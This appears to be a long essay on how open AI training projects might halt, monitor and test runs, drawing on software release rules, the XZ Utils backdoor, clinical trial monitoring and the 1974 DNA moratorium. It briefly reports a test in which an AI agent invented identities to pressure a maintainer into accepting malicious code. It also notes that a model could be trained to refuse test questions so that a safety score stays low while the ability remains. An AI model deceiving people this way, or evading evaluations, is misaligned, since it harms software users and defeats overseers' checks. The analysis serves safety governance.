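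No one can veto a release. It needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against, so three members can release a version over the objections of two. The community will usually cancel the vote if somebody finds a serious problem, but in most cases the final decision belongs to the release manager, who prepares that version.

Letting members veto code changes but not releases seems backwards, since the release is what reaches users. The likely reason is that vetoing a release would do more harm. When a member vetoes a change, the code stays as it was and the proposer can revise the change and try again. A veto on a release would let one person deprive every user of months of finished work, including security fixes. The foundation acknowledges in *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* that even the veto on code changes looks like a recipe for gridlock, but denies that it is one.

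A project that applied the veto on code changes to a training run would first have to decide what counts as a change. If halting the run counts, a single engineer who wants it to finish can veto the halt. If each further week of training counts, a single objector can stop the run. Only the second definition helps with safety, and it works much like a permit that expires.

Apache's release rule is a poor model for publishing checkpoints. Someone who installs a faulty program can usually install the corrected version later, but nobody can recall published weights. If one biologist on a team of ten thinks a checkpoint could help someone make a weapon, three votes in favour should not be enough to publish it. One objection should be enough to block publication, at least until others have examined the evidence.

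The Apache Software Foundation's idea of a release also depends on people waiting for an official one. The foundation's *Release Policy* defines a release as anything a project publishes beyond its development community, and counts people who merely follow the developers' mailing list as part of that community. Its *Release Creation Process* describes a package as "just a set of files prepared by an individual" until the committee has voted. Cautious software users can wait for the official version, but someone looking for a dangerous model would not care whether the checkpoint was official.

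### Objections that lapse, and releases that need everyone

An Apache veto can last indefinitely, but other projects set limits. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, one collaborator can block a change by giving a clear reason, but has to remain available to discuss it. If a colleague asks for clarification and hears nothing for seven days, a collaborator may dismiss the objection. If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a steering committee.

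The database project MariaDB allows each member of its Maintainer Council one veto every three years. A veto halts the decision and forces the council to reconsider, after which a two-thirds majority can override it. According to MariaDB's *Hear Ye, Hear Ye*, such safeguards let people pause a consequential decision without allowing one person to block the project permanently. That aim also makes sense for a training run, but the limit on vetoes doesn't, because a member who saw a worrying test result might keep quiet to save the veto for something worse.

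The Fedora Project, which makes a version of Linux, holds a meeting before each public release, where representatives of development, quality assurance and release engineering must all approve it. The quality team has to refuse if its tests are incomplete or if the release has an unresolved "blocker", a bug that the project has agreed is serious enough to stop a release. Without approval, the release slips by a week. Once all three teams approve, no later test result can reverse the decision. An AI project could usefully copy everything except that last rule, since someone may discover a dangerous capability at any time before publication.

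### Which rule suits a halt?

A majority vote is too slow to start a pause in training. Apache's votes generally run for at least 72 hours so that people in every time zone can take part, and Marin's large run would have completed almost 4% of its training in that time. The voters would also include many people who had spent months working to finish the run.

Apache also uses *lazy consensus*, in which someone announces a plan and goes ahead if nobody objects within, say, three days. Ordering a halt this way is as slow as holding a vote. It is also a dangerous way to end a halt, because a biologist who is on holiday counts as agreeing to restart. MariaDB's rule that silence does not count as approval is better for deciding whether to restart.

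A named safety officer can act within minutes, and everybody knows whom to call. But one person may be asleep or mistaken, or may give in to colleagues who want to continue. A deputy helps when the officer is asleep, but only partly protects against mistakes and pressure from colleagues.

The most suitable rule is the one already suggested for shared pause keys: one person may stop the run, but several must agree to resume it. A short mistaken halt costs money, whereas a mistaken restart could produce a dangerous model that the project then publishes. Restarts are also surprisingly likely if one person can order them. Suppose a halt is justified, but each of 20 people independently has a 10% chance of thinking it isn't. If any of them can restart the run, the chance that somebody will want to is:

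1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If a restart needs three votes from a panel of five, the chance that enough members make the same mistake is less than 1%.

Apache Incubator's *How decisions get made* requires anyone who casts a binding vote in favor of a release to have downloaded, verified and built it. Likewise, a panel member who votes to resume training should have read the test results and checked any repair.

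### What false alarms cost

Giving many people the power to stop a run means more mistaken halts. Suppose each of 20 people may stop the run alone, and each does so wrongly in 2% of months. If their mistakes are independent, then:

chance of at least one wrongful halt in a month = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Over an 80-day run, the chance rises to about 65%. Leaving the 704 chips of Marin's large run idle for a day would waste about 16,900 chip-hours, worth $68,000 to $169,000 at the $4 to $10 per chip-hour used earlier. If the team took a week to settle a dispute, one wrongful halt would cost $470,000 to $1.2 million.

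A project can reduce this cost in two ways. It can let a lone halt lapse after 24 hours unless a second person confirms it, or it can require two signatures before the run stops at all. With two signatures, a wrongful halt needs at least two of the 20 to make a mistake in the same month:

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 6%

The table assumes that nobody wrongly confirms a lone halt, and that any halt without a time limit lasts a week.

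| Rule | Chance of a wrongful halt in a month | Average idle time a month | Average cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person stops the run, with no time limit | 33% | 2.8 days | $190,000–470,000 |
| One person stops the run, but the halt lapses after 24 hours unless confirmed | 33% | 0.4 days | $27,000–68,000 |
| Two people must sign to stop the run | 6% | 0.4 days | $28,000–71,000 |

The automatic expiry and the second signature save almost the same amount of money, but the expiry rule is more likely to stop a run quickly in a real emergency. Suppose only three of the 20 people can interpret a test for biological weapons, and each has a 50% chance of seeing the result and acting on it within an hour. At least one of them will do so seven times in eight, but at least two will do so only half the time. Under the expiry rule, one person can stop the run immediately and then has a day to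 find a colleague to confirm the halt.

People's mistakes may not be independent. If a test gives a misleading score, several people may believe it at once. Wrongful halts would then come in clusters, and requiring a second signature would prevent fewer of them, so someone would still need to check the test itself.

The halt could also expire while everyone is away for the weekend, restarting a dangerous run. To prevent that, the project needs a rota of people who must review any halt within the day. If one of them confirms it, the halt should last until the panel votes to resume the run. If none does, the person who ordered the halt should not be able to renew it alone, or one objector could stop the project indefinitely.

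### How a newcomer gained release rights at XZ Utils

The people who hold these rights also have to be trustworthy, and someone with bad intentions can look like an ideal recruit. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools used in many Linux systems. In 2021 it depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, when someone calling themselves Jia Tan began to help. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) gives the sequence:

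- In October 2021 Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch, followed by more useful work.
- From April to June 2022, accounts in the names of Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. They were probably fakes. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby.
- By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan could add changes directly to the project's code.
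- In March 2023, 17 months after the first patch, Jia Tan issued a release for the first time.
- In February 2024 Jia Tan issued a version with a hidden *backdoor*, which would let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were using an unusual amount of processor time. Linux distributions had started to adopt the affected version, and some had shipped it in test releases.

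Public code offered limited protection because the attack depended on the release step. The hostile program was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the packaged release. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) notes that release packages normally differ a little from the public code, so the extra script did not stand out. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both bad releases. Collin had never shared access to the project's main website or its original code server, so he could still work there when GitHub suspended his account and Jia Tan's.

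An open AI project has a similar weakness if one person uploads its checkpoints, because the uploaded file may not contain the model described in the public logs. A second person should compare the file with the run's own record before release.

The XZ case also suggests granting the right to stop a run more freely than a vote on resuming it. Under the 24-hour rule, a malicious newcomer who could stop a run would waste at most a day of computing before colleagues reviewed the halt and took the right away. Someone who could restart a run alone might undo a halt that others had ordered for good reason. Long and useful service is weak evidence that a person should have that power, since Jia Tan had such a record.

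Requiring three votes to resume helps only if three different people cast them. Besides Kumar and Ens, an account named Hans Jansen supplied code that the backdoor relied on and later urged Debian to adopt the compromised version. An attacker with that many identities could fill a majority of a five-person panel, so its members, like the holders of pause keys, must be identified. Participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a meeting on the security of government software supply chains, stressed the importance of knowing who develops and provides software. A limit like Python's on members from one employer would make the panel harder to take over, and having several members would protect each from the kind of pressure Collin faced alone.

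Such a campaign may no longer take years. In July 2026, an AI agent being tested invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute. The agent was active for only a few days, and the maintainer refused the code.

### Stopping a release is cheap

A software project can delay a release with little disruption, as Fedora did in April 2026. Version 44 still had several release-blocking bugs, so Williamson (2026), in *F44 Blocker Review meeting*, cancelled the decision meeting and declared the 14 April date a "no-go". The project would work through the bugs and try for 21 April. Meanwhile, developers could keep working and people could keep using the previous version.

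Stopping Marin's large run for the same week would have cost up to $1.2 million. A volunteer who would delay a Linux release might hesitate to spend that much of somebody else's money because of an ambiguous test result. Fedora's quality team doesn't have to make that judgement, because an unresolved blocker delays the release. An AI project could similarly agree on a test score that stops the run, and reduce the waste by using the idle chips to examine the suspect checkpoint.

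## How do clinical trials and public science decide to stop?

A large clinical trial is harder to stop than a Linux release. Stopping too early may waste years of work and leave the organisers not knowing whether the treatment helps, while stopping too late may injure participants. Since the 1960s, some medical researchers have dealt with this by showing interim results to almost nobody but a small group of outsiders. Molecular biologists were more public in 1974, when they announced in *Science* that they were postponing some of their experiments and asked everyone else to do the same.

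### Who sees the results of an unfinished trial

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients get the new treatment and which get the comparison, often a placebo. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. Somebody still has to check whether the treatment is doing harm, often a *data monitoring committee* of independent experts. An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed such committees in 1967 because it thought the people closest to a trial could not be fully objective about its early results.

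The usual procedure, according to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, is as follows:

1. A statistician with no other role in running the trial compares the treatment groups and prepares a report.
2. In an open session, the committee discusses recruitment, dropouts and the quality of the data with the trial's organisers.
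3. In a closed session, only the committee and the statistician look at how patients in each group have fared.
4. The committee recommends that the trial continue, change, pause or stop, and reveals as little of the data as it can.

The data monitoring committee makes recommendations, but the *sponsor*, the company or public body responsible for the trial, makes the final decision. The FDA's draft is not yet in effect, as Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* points out. However, ICH, an international council of drug regulators and manufacturers, also gives the committee an advisory role in its current guideline on good clinical practice. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious harm.

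The sponsor has limited freedom to reject a recommendation. If the recommendation concerns serious side effects, the sponsor must investigate and may have to report the matter to the FDA. It also hasn't seen the comparison between the groups, so it would be rejecting the advice of the only people who have. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises executives who can see all the evidence and argue about it.

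### Five looks at the same data

By convention, researchers call a difference between two treatments statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the treatments are equally good, a single test at the end of the trial will therefore give a false positive, a significant difference that isn't real, 5% of the time. If the researchers also test the data along the way, and stop as soon as they see a significant result, a false positive becomes more likely. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) puts the false-positive rate at 8% for two looks at the data, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred. The rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

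Five unrelated trials would do worse, with a combined rate of:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The rate for five looks at one trial is lower because each look includes the patients from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and demand stronger evidence at each. With five looks, a result counts only if it is significant at the 1.58% level. He applied this rule to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. By the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other (53% against 34%). That difference would pass an ordinary 5% test but misses the stricter level, and Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive". In his survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had examined their results along the way, but 22 of the 38 whose organisers answered a question about stopping rules had none.

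Many trials now use *O'Brien–Fleming boundaries*, which are very strict at first and relax as the data accumulate. They apply to the statistic *z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance). A single test at the 5% level requires a z of 1.96. With five equally spaced looks, the requirement at look number k is:

z = 2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

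| Look | Share of the data | O'Brien–Fleming: z needed | The same boundary as a significance level | Pocock's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 1.58% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% | 1.58% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% | 1.58% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% | 1.58% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% | 1.58% |

Both methods keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming version makes it almost impossible to stop a trial based on a handful of early patients, which leaves the final test nearly as easy to pass as if nobody had looked at the data earlier. The lymphoma result, with a z of 2.06, would just have passed that final test. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers have to choose their boundaries before the trial begins. Otherwise, someone who had already seen the data could pick whichever method gave the answer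 they wanted.

These boundaries guard against declaring a benefit too soon. The FDA generally accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm, since continuing by mistake could injure people.

### A public watching a live curve

Anyone who follows a training run on a public dashboard is taking repeated looks. Suppose a project runs a hacking test on 20 checkpoints, and a harmless model has a 5% chance each time of scoring high enough to cause alarm. Pocock's percentages don't apply exactly, because a trial's data accumulate while each checkpoint takes the test afresh. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

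1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Reusing the same questions would make the errors less independent and lower that figure somewhat. But outsiders will also run their own tests, and whoever gets the most startling score is the most likely to post it.

Software companies have the same problem when they check results partway through a comparison of two web page versions. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations in which this "naive peeking" raised the false-positive rate above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries kept the rate close to 5%, and with one interim look they increased the maximum sample size by less than 4%.

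O'Brien–Fleming boundaries would suit a safety test badly, though. They discount early results because a trial has few patients at that stage, and an apparent effect often fades as more arrive. A model that can already write working attacks after 20% of its training is dangerous at that point, and it will probably improve. The project should apply the same threshold at every checkpoint and deal with false alarms by retesting. If an alarming score leads to a second test on new questions, with its own independent 5% error rate, a harmless model fails both tests only 0.25% of the time. Over 20 checkpoints that comes to:

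1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 5%

The run could stop at the first alarm and resume within hours if the model passes a second test. On average, a harmless model would cause one such interruption during the whole run, which is acceptable. The project would have to announce the retest rule in advance, or people would suspect the team of testing again until it got the answer it wanted.

### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested Contrave, a weight-loss drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion. The FDA had delayed approval because earlier trials found small rises in blood pressure and heart rate, and it wanted evidence that the drug did not cause heart attacks or strokes. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports that 8,910 overweight or obese patients took part at 266 US centres, half of them on a placebo. The researchers counted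 each patient's first heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular disease.

They compared the groups with a *hazard ratio*, the rate of these events among patients given the drug divided by the rate among those given the placebo. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the drug doubles the risk. After about 87 events, a quarter of the 378 expected, the trial had to rule out a ratio of 2.0 or higher before the FDA would consider approval. By the end, it had to rule out 1.4 or higher. A small team at the sponsor, Orexigen, could see the first result to apply for approval, and the FDA agreed to keep it confidential. No one running the trial was to learn the result until the end.

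The secrecy failed in stages. The monitoring committee gave Orexigen the early result in November 2013. When the FDA approved the drug in September 2014, it complained that far more people knew the result than the application required. Orexigen had shared it widely within the company and with business partners, according to TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*. The FDA ruled that the trial could no longer be used to clear the second hurdle, but encouraged Orexigen to finish it. In March 2015, Orexigen made the result public through a filing with the US financial regulator and a patent that claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk. News reports presented the drug as good for the heart.

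By then the monitoring committee had newer data, and the benefit had almost gone:

| Stage of the trial | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 (0.39–0.90) |
| 50% of planned events | 102 | 90 | 0.88 (0.57–1.34) |
| End of the trial, at 64% | 124 | 119 | 0.95 (0.65–1.38) |

The first row has a 95% interval and the others have stricter 99.7% intervals, but the change is clear from the event counts alone. Subtracting the first row from the second gives 43 new events on placebo and 55 on the drug, so the drug group did worse during that period.

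The early result had looked significant by the ordinary test, with a z of about 2.5, but an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for the first of four equally spaced looks would have required about 4. The pattern of deaths was also suspicious. The largest difference was in cardiovascular deaths, 19 on placebo against 5 on the drug, and it came almost entirely from patients who had already stopped taking their pills. Of those patients, 12 had died in the placebo group and one in the drug group, a difference the drug is unlikely to explain.

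The academics on the trial's steering committee recommended ending it on 12 May 2015, and Orexigen and its partner Takeda agreed. The committee acted because it had concluded that publication had destroyed the trial's scientific integrity and because it feared that doctors would prescribe the drug to protect the heart, not because the drug had proved harmful or beneficial. Nissen, who chaired the committee, told TCTMD that it had not wanted to stop but had no choice. To correct the false impression, the committee released part of the 50% analysis.

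The upper limit of the final interval, 1.38, is below the 1.4 the trial had to rule out. Nissen and colleagues still refused to claim that the trial had met this second requirement, because the plan allowed that claim only after all 378 events. They said a new trial would need at least three to four years to settle the question. DecenTrialz's *Effect of Naltrexone Hydrochloride ER and Bupropion Hydrochloride ER Combination* lists a later trial of the same drug as still recruiting. In an editorial reported in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Sharfstein and Psaty warned that more breaches like this could force the FDA to demand complete safety studies before any approval.

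Part of this harm has no equivalent in a training run. Patients who believe a drug works may behave differently or leave the trial to get it elsewhere, and doctors may treat them differently. Watching a chart doesn't change a model's weights unless the team reacts by adjusting the run, and Marin's engineers regularly adjust their runs midway.

The early result Orexigen published was also favorable. An open project could make the same mistake by announcing that its half-trained model had passed every safety test. People would remember the reassurance, and the team would find it harder to stop training later. The early LIGHT result at least estimated the effect of the same drug, whereas a finished model may have quite different abilities from the half-trained one.

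### The biologists' letter of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut pieces of DNA from different organisms and join them together. They copied this *recombinant DNA* by putting it into bacteria, usually *E. coli*. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes *E. coli* as familiar, easy to grow and not especially dangerous. But some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford.

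Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published their answer as an open letter. The eleven signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done some of the first recombinant experiments. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of work:

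- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have them;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The letter advised caution, but no deferral, for experiments with ordinary animal DNA. The deferral it requested for certain other experiments was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. So the pause had a defined scope, a condition for ending and a deadline for discussing it.

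No law required anyone to comply. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and as "universally observed". That is difficult to prove, since a laboratory that broke it would probably have kept quiet. Compliance was probably easier because few laboratories had the skills, and most of those depended on public grants and on one another's good opinion. The signatories were also giving up experiments they could have done themselves, which made their request more persuasive.

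Berg, Maxine Singer and Richard Roblin organised the promised meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 scientists from several countries attended, along with lawyers and, according to The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, policymakers and journalists. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, but kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines. A request among colleagues had become a condition of NIH funding, though it did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

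Critics object that the organisers confined the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. They also object that scientists with careers in the field set the terms for resuming the research, while people who lived near the laboratories had no say. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, voted for its own moratorium. Other critics think the precautions were excessive, since the feared outbreaks never came.

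AI developers could easily copy the form of the letter. They could name a kind of training, such as letting models practise hacking with access to the live internet, and publicly agree to defer it until they had adequate safeguards. They would not need confidential evidence to do this. Berg and colleagues wrote that their concern rested on potential rather than demonstrated risk, so they had no dangerous result to hide, unlike the scientists in the later dispute over H5N1 influenza.

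The scientists who called for a pause on some DNA splicing in 1974 also asked people not to *start* certain experiments. An AI project could more easily promise not to start a type of training than abandon a run halfway through, with hundreds of rented chips and a deadline. But the promise would be harder to enforce than in 1974, because far more people can post-train a public model than could splice DNA then, and many of them don't need a grant.

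### A monitoring committee for a training run

A public agreement of this kind can settle which work is too risky to start, but someone still has to judge ambiguous results during a run. An open project could appoint a committee to do that, perhaps the same panel that votes on whether to resume after a halt.

The FDA's standard of independence would exclude anyone who works on the run or has a financial tie to the sponsor or a direct competitor. The FDA also advises against members with strong known views on the treatment. For Marin, that would rule out Open Athena's staff, employees of rival laboratories, and people who have campaigned for or against open models. This might leave very few experts in, say, biological weapons and language models. The FDA warns that too rigid a definition can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, though a trial can still consult them in a limited role.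 A project could likewise let its own engineers explain the run to the committee without giving them a vote.

Trial committees work under a written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient enrols. A training project's charter could name the tests, the checkpoints at which the committee will run them, the scores that count as alarming and the recommendations it may make. All of this could be public, except test questions whose release would help an attacker or spoil the test. The committee would then find it harder to change the threshold for a model everyone wants to finish.

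The private view of results is much harder to reproduce. The division into open and closed sessions fits well enough, since the loss curve, the data and the state of the machines could stay public while only the committee saw scores for dangerous capabilities. But anyone with the checkpoint could run the same tests, so the committee would need something like the three-week delay considered earlier.

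If a committee speaks only when it is worried, its silence or an emergency meeting can also give a result away. A trial's data monitoring committee (DMC) meets on a schedule and, after most reviews, sends the sponsor a single sentence. The FDA suggests "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." An AI committee could publish a similarly routine notice every week.

A weekly meeting may still be too slow. The FDA doubts the value of committees for short trials, where the treatment may be over before the members can meet. It suggests building in pauses instead, for example before doctors raise the dose. A training project could plan a pause before the model first gets tools or starts reinforcement learning, since its abilities are likely to change then. Between pauses, someone on call would need the power to halt the run until the committee could meet.

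Clinical trials give the sponsor the final decision, but a regulator hears about it. Giving Marin's leaders the final decision would be riskier because there is no regulator to inform. Marin could partly make up for this by promising to publish any recommendation to stop, along with its leaders' reasons if they overruled it. After the run, the committee could release its scores and minutes, leaving out anything that would help an attacker, so that outsiders could judge whether it had been too cautious or too lenient.

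## Can dangerous capabilities be tested for in full view?

A monitoring committee depends on good tests, and publishing a test can ruin it. Developers train language models on text from the public web, so a question that appears online today may be in the next model's training data. The model's score on that question will then be a poor guide to its ability. Even so, a project can do most of its testing for dangerous capabilities in public:

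| Part of the testing | Can it be public? |
|---|---|
| The score that counts as alarming, and who must act on it | Yes, before the run starts |
| The training data, and the rules for filtering it | Mostly, but not a ready-made collection of the harmful documents removed |
| The questions and correct answers | Only after the last checkpoint has taken the test, and never if they would help an attacker |
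| The model's answers | At the same time as the questions, because the answers often give them away |
| A copy of the model deliberately trained to be as dangerous as possible | No |

### How test questions get into training data

The leaked mathematics questions that lowered the score of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model came from a test called GSM8K. The engineers had changed their code to exclude the file containing them, but the run used an older copy of the data that was still on the cluster.

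The model scored 54.7%, compared with 76.4% for Ai2's Olmo 2. According to Marin's retrospective, the leaked copies lacked the special tags that mark calculations in the standard version, and those tags then disrupted the model's answers. After the team repeated the last phase of training with cleaner data and better shuffling, the score rose to 69.1%.

Leaked questions can lower a score as well as raise it. In a test of weapons knowledge, a misleadingly low score would be worse than a misleadingly high one, because the team would take it as a reason to continue training.

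Marin now removes any document that shares an exact sequence of 13 words with one of its benchmarks. Held reports that this removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the raw collection. Held also warns that data labelled for training may contain a benchmark's test set, and the filter should catch those questions despite the wrong label. But it can't catch a question that has been reworded or translated. If a test asks how long two pumps take to fill a tank, and a web page asks the same about two taps and a bath, the filter will keep the page and the model can learn the answer from it.

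Rewordings like these are common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used software that compares passages by meaning to search Olmo 3's open training data, covering 1% of the pretraining data and all the data used to fine-tune one version of the model. They found equivalents of 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and word-for-word copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. The 78% is an estimate because a language model judged which programming problems were equivalent.

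Researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test. On some tests, its score rose by about 20% on both the half it had seen and the half it had not. Its scores on related tests mostly stayed the same, so it had improved at that test without gaining much general skill. A hacking score inflated in this way would cause a false alarm, which a second test with fresh questions could expose.

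Even a small leak can distort results. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, added copies of a mathematics test to web text and trained small models on the mixture. A single copy pushed the loss below the minimum they had estimated for clean data. However, their largest model had only 344 million parameters, and one copy would be a much smaller share of Marin's 18 trillion tokens.

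Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's data because Ai2 publishes it. The public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches several open collections for benchmark questions, and anyone can submit a new benchmark. The owner of a secret test shouldn't submit it there, but can download Marin's data and search it privately. With a private company's model, the test's owner would have to hand over the questions or trust the company to do the search.

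### Questions that only the tester has

A *held-out test* avoids most of these problems because the developer never has the questions. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had people write 1,000 new questions to match the difficulty of GSM8K and published only 50 of them. If a model does much better on GSM8K than on the new questions, it has probably trained on GSM8K or very similar data.

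Open development makes it easier to keep a test secret, because the tester can download a public checkpoint's weights and run the test on a machine with no internet connection. To test a private model, an outsider usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Scale AI acknowledges that it still relies on developers not to train on variations of its test problems.

The tester should be outside the project, since a team that keeps its code, discussions and results in public has no natural place to keep test questions confidential. A university or a government institute could hold the questions and report only the score. The project would then have to trust the tester, and its supporters might not. If the tester announces that a model has failed a test nobody else has seen, supporters may suspect that it chose the questions or the pass mark after seeing the results.

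### Fingerprinting a hidden test

The tester can answer that suspicion with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. It works like a fingerprint. If anyone changes a single comma in the file, the string comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the run, the tester puts the questions, the correct answers, the scoring program and the alarming score into one file. The tester also adds a long random number, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the fingerprint.
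2. The tester publishes the fingerprint, and the project copies it to the public page for the run.
3. During the run, the tester downloads checkpoints and tests them in private.
4. After the run, the tester publishes the file. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and repeat the test on the same checkpoints.

Repeating the test needs the exact checkpoints, which an open project can provide and a private company normally won't.

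A matching fingerprint proves only that the file has not changed. The questions may still have been poor, or someone may have leaked them. A dishonest tester could also register ten tests and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. The project can prevent that by listing every fingerprint before the run and expecting a file for each one afterwards.

Later models may train on test questions that have been published, so the tester will need new ones for the next run. This is expensive when specialists have to write them. Some questions should never become public, such as those that describe how to make a virus more infectious.

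In that case the tester can fingerprint each question separately and later reveal a random sample. Suppose a tester with 1,000 questions secretly changed 50 of them after seeing the results. If the tester then has to reveal 50 questions chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is a changed question is:

1 − (950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 901/951) ≈ 93%

The tester must not choose the sample. The project could select it using the numbers from a public lottery drawn after the run. If publishing even a sample would be dangerous, a second institution could check the whole file in private.

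### Marin's forecasts as a model

A project can publish the alarming score in advance even if the questions stay hidden, much as Marin publishes its loss forecasts.

Those forecasts rely on *scaling laws*. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, the loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation. A common form of the relationship is:

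loss = E + A ÷ C^α

Here C is the computation, and E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. Engineers train a series of small models, find the values of E, A and α that best fit the results, and use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger model.

Marin's forecasts have been very accurate. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of models trained to study scaling. The team predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computation than the run itself. Dial reports that two later runs, including Snowball's, finished within 1% of their targets.

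A safety threshold could go on the same public page as the loss forecast. The page would list the fingerprint of the hidden test, the checkpoints that will take it, the tools and number of attempts the model will get, the score at which the run will stop, and the name of the person who will stop it. The number of attempts matters because a model that fails once may succeed on the twentieth try.

A team may also be tempted to keep its score just below a published threshold. It could train the model to refuse the kinds of questions in the test, which would lower the score without removing the ability. This is easier when the test is public, so keeping the questions hidden helps here too.

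Open Athena called its forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during the run. A lower bound is the right way to promise quality, but a safety forecast has to be an upper bound on dangerous capabilities, and every improvement during the run makes that upper bound less reliable.

### Why predicting the loss does not predict a dangerous skill

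Very little of the text behind the average loss concerns any one dangerous subject. Suppose 0.1% of it is about attacking computer systems, and the model's loss on that part falls from 2.0 to 1.6, which is a big improvement. The average loss then falls by:

0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004

If the average was 2.0, this change is 0.02%, a tenth of the error in Marin's best forecast. The model could become much better at hacking while its loss stayed close to the forecast.

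Skills also develop in different ways. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss hides useful information and that no single type of curve fits every task. It proposes training a separate neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens.

Skills that need many correct steps can appear suddenly. If an attack takes 20 steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of its attacks. At 90% it completes 12%, and at 95% it completes 36%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore take a model from almost harmless to a serious problem.

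Better training methods can also make an old compute limit useless. Feuer reports that Snowball, before post-training, beat Marin's 32-billion-parameter model on that model's own set of tests while using a tenth of the computation. A compute limit set to stop any model stronger than the older one would have let Snowball through. Post-training then adds abilities that forecasts of pretraining loss don't cover.

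However, there is some evidence that evaluation scores can be predicted. Marin also forecasts scores on GSM8K, the knowledge test MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, late November 2026) found that evaluation scores, like losses, follow predictable paths throughout training across many kinds of model. If hacking scores behave the same way, a project could estimate before a run when its model will reach the threshold.

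A forecast would need small models that can do at least some of the test, because if all of them score zero, the team has no trend to extend. Dividing an attack into easier steps and forecasting each one might help. For now, a forecast is a good way to decide which checkpoints to test first, but the team still has to test them.

### Filtering the training data

A project can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. The project chooses the filter before the run, when reviewers can still examine it and suggest changes without anyone having to order a halt.

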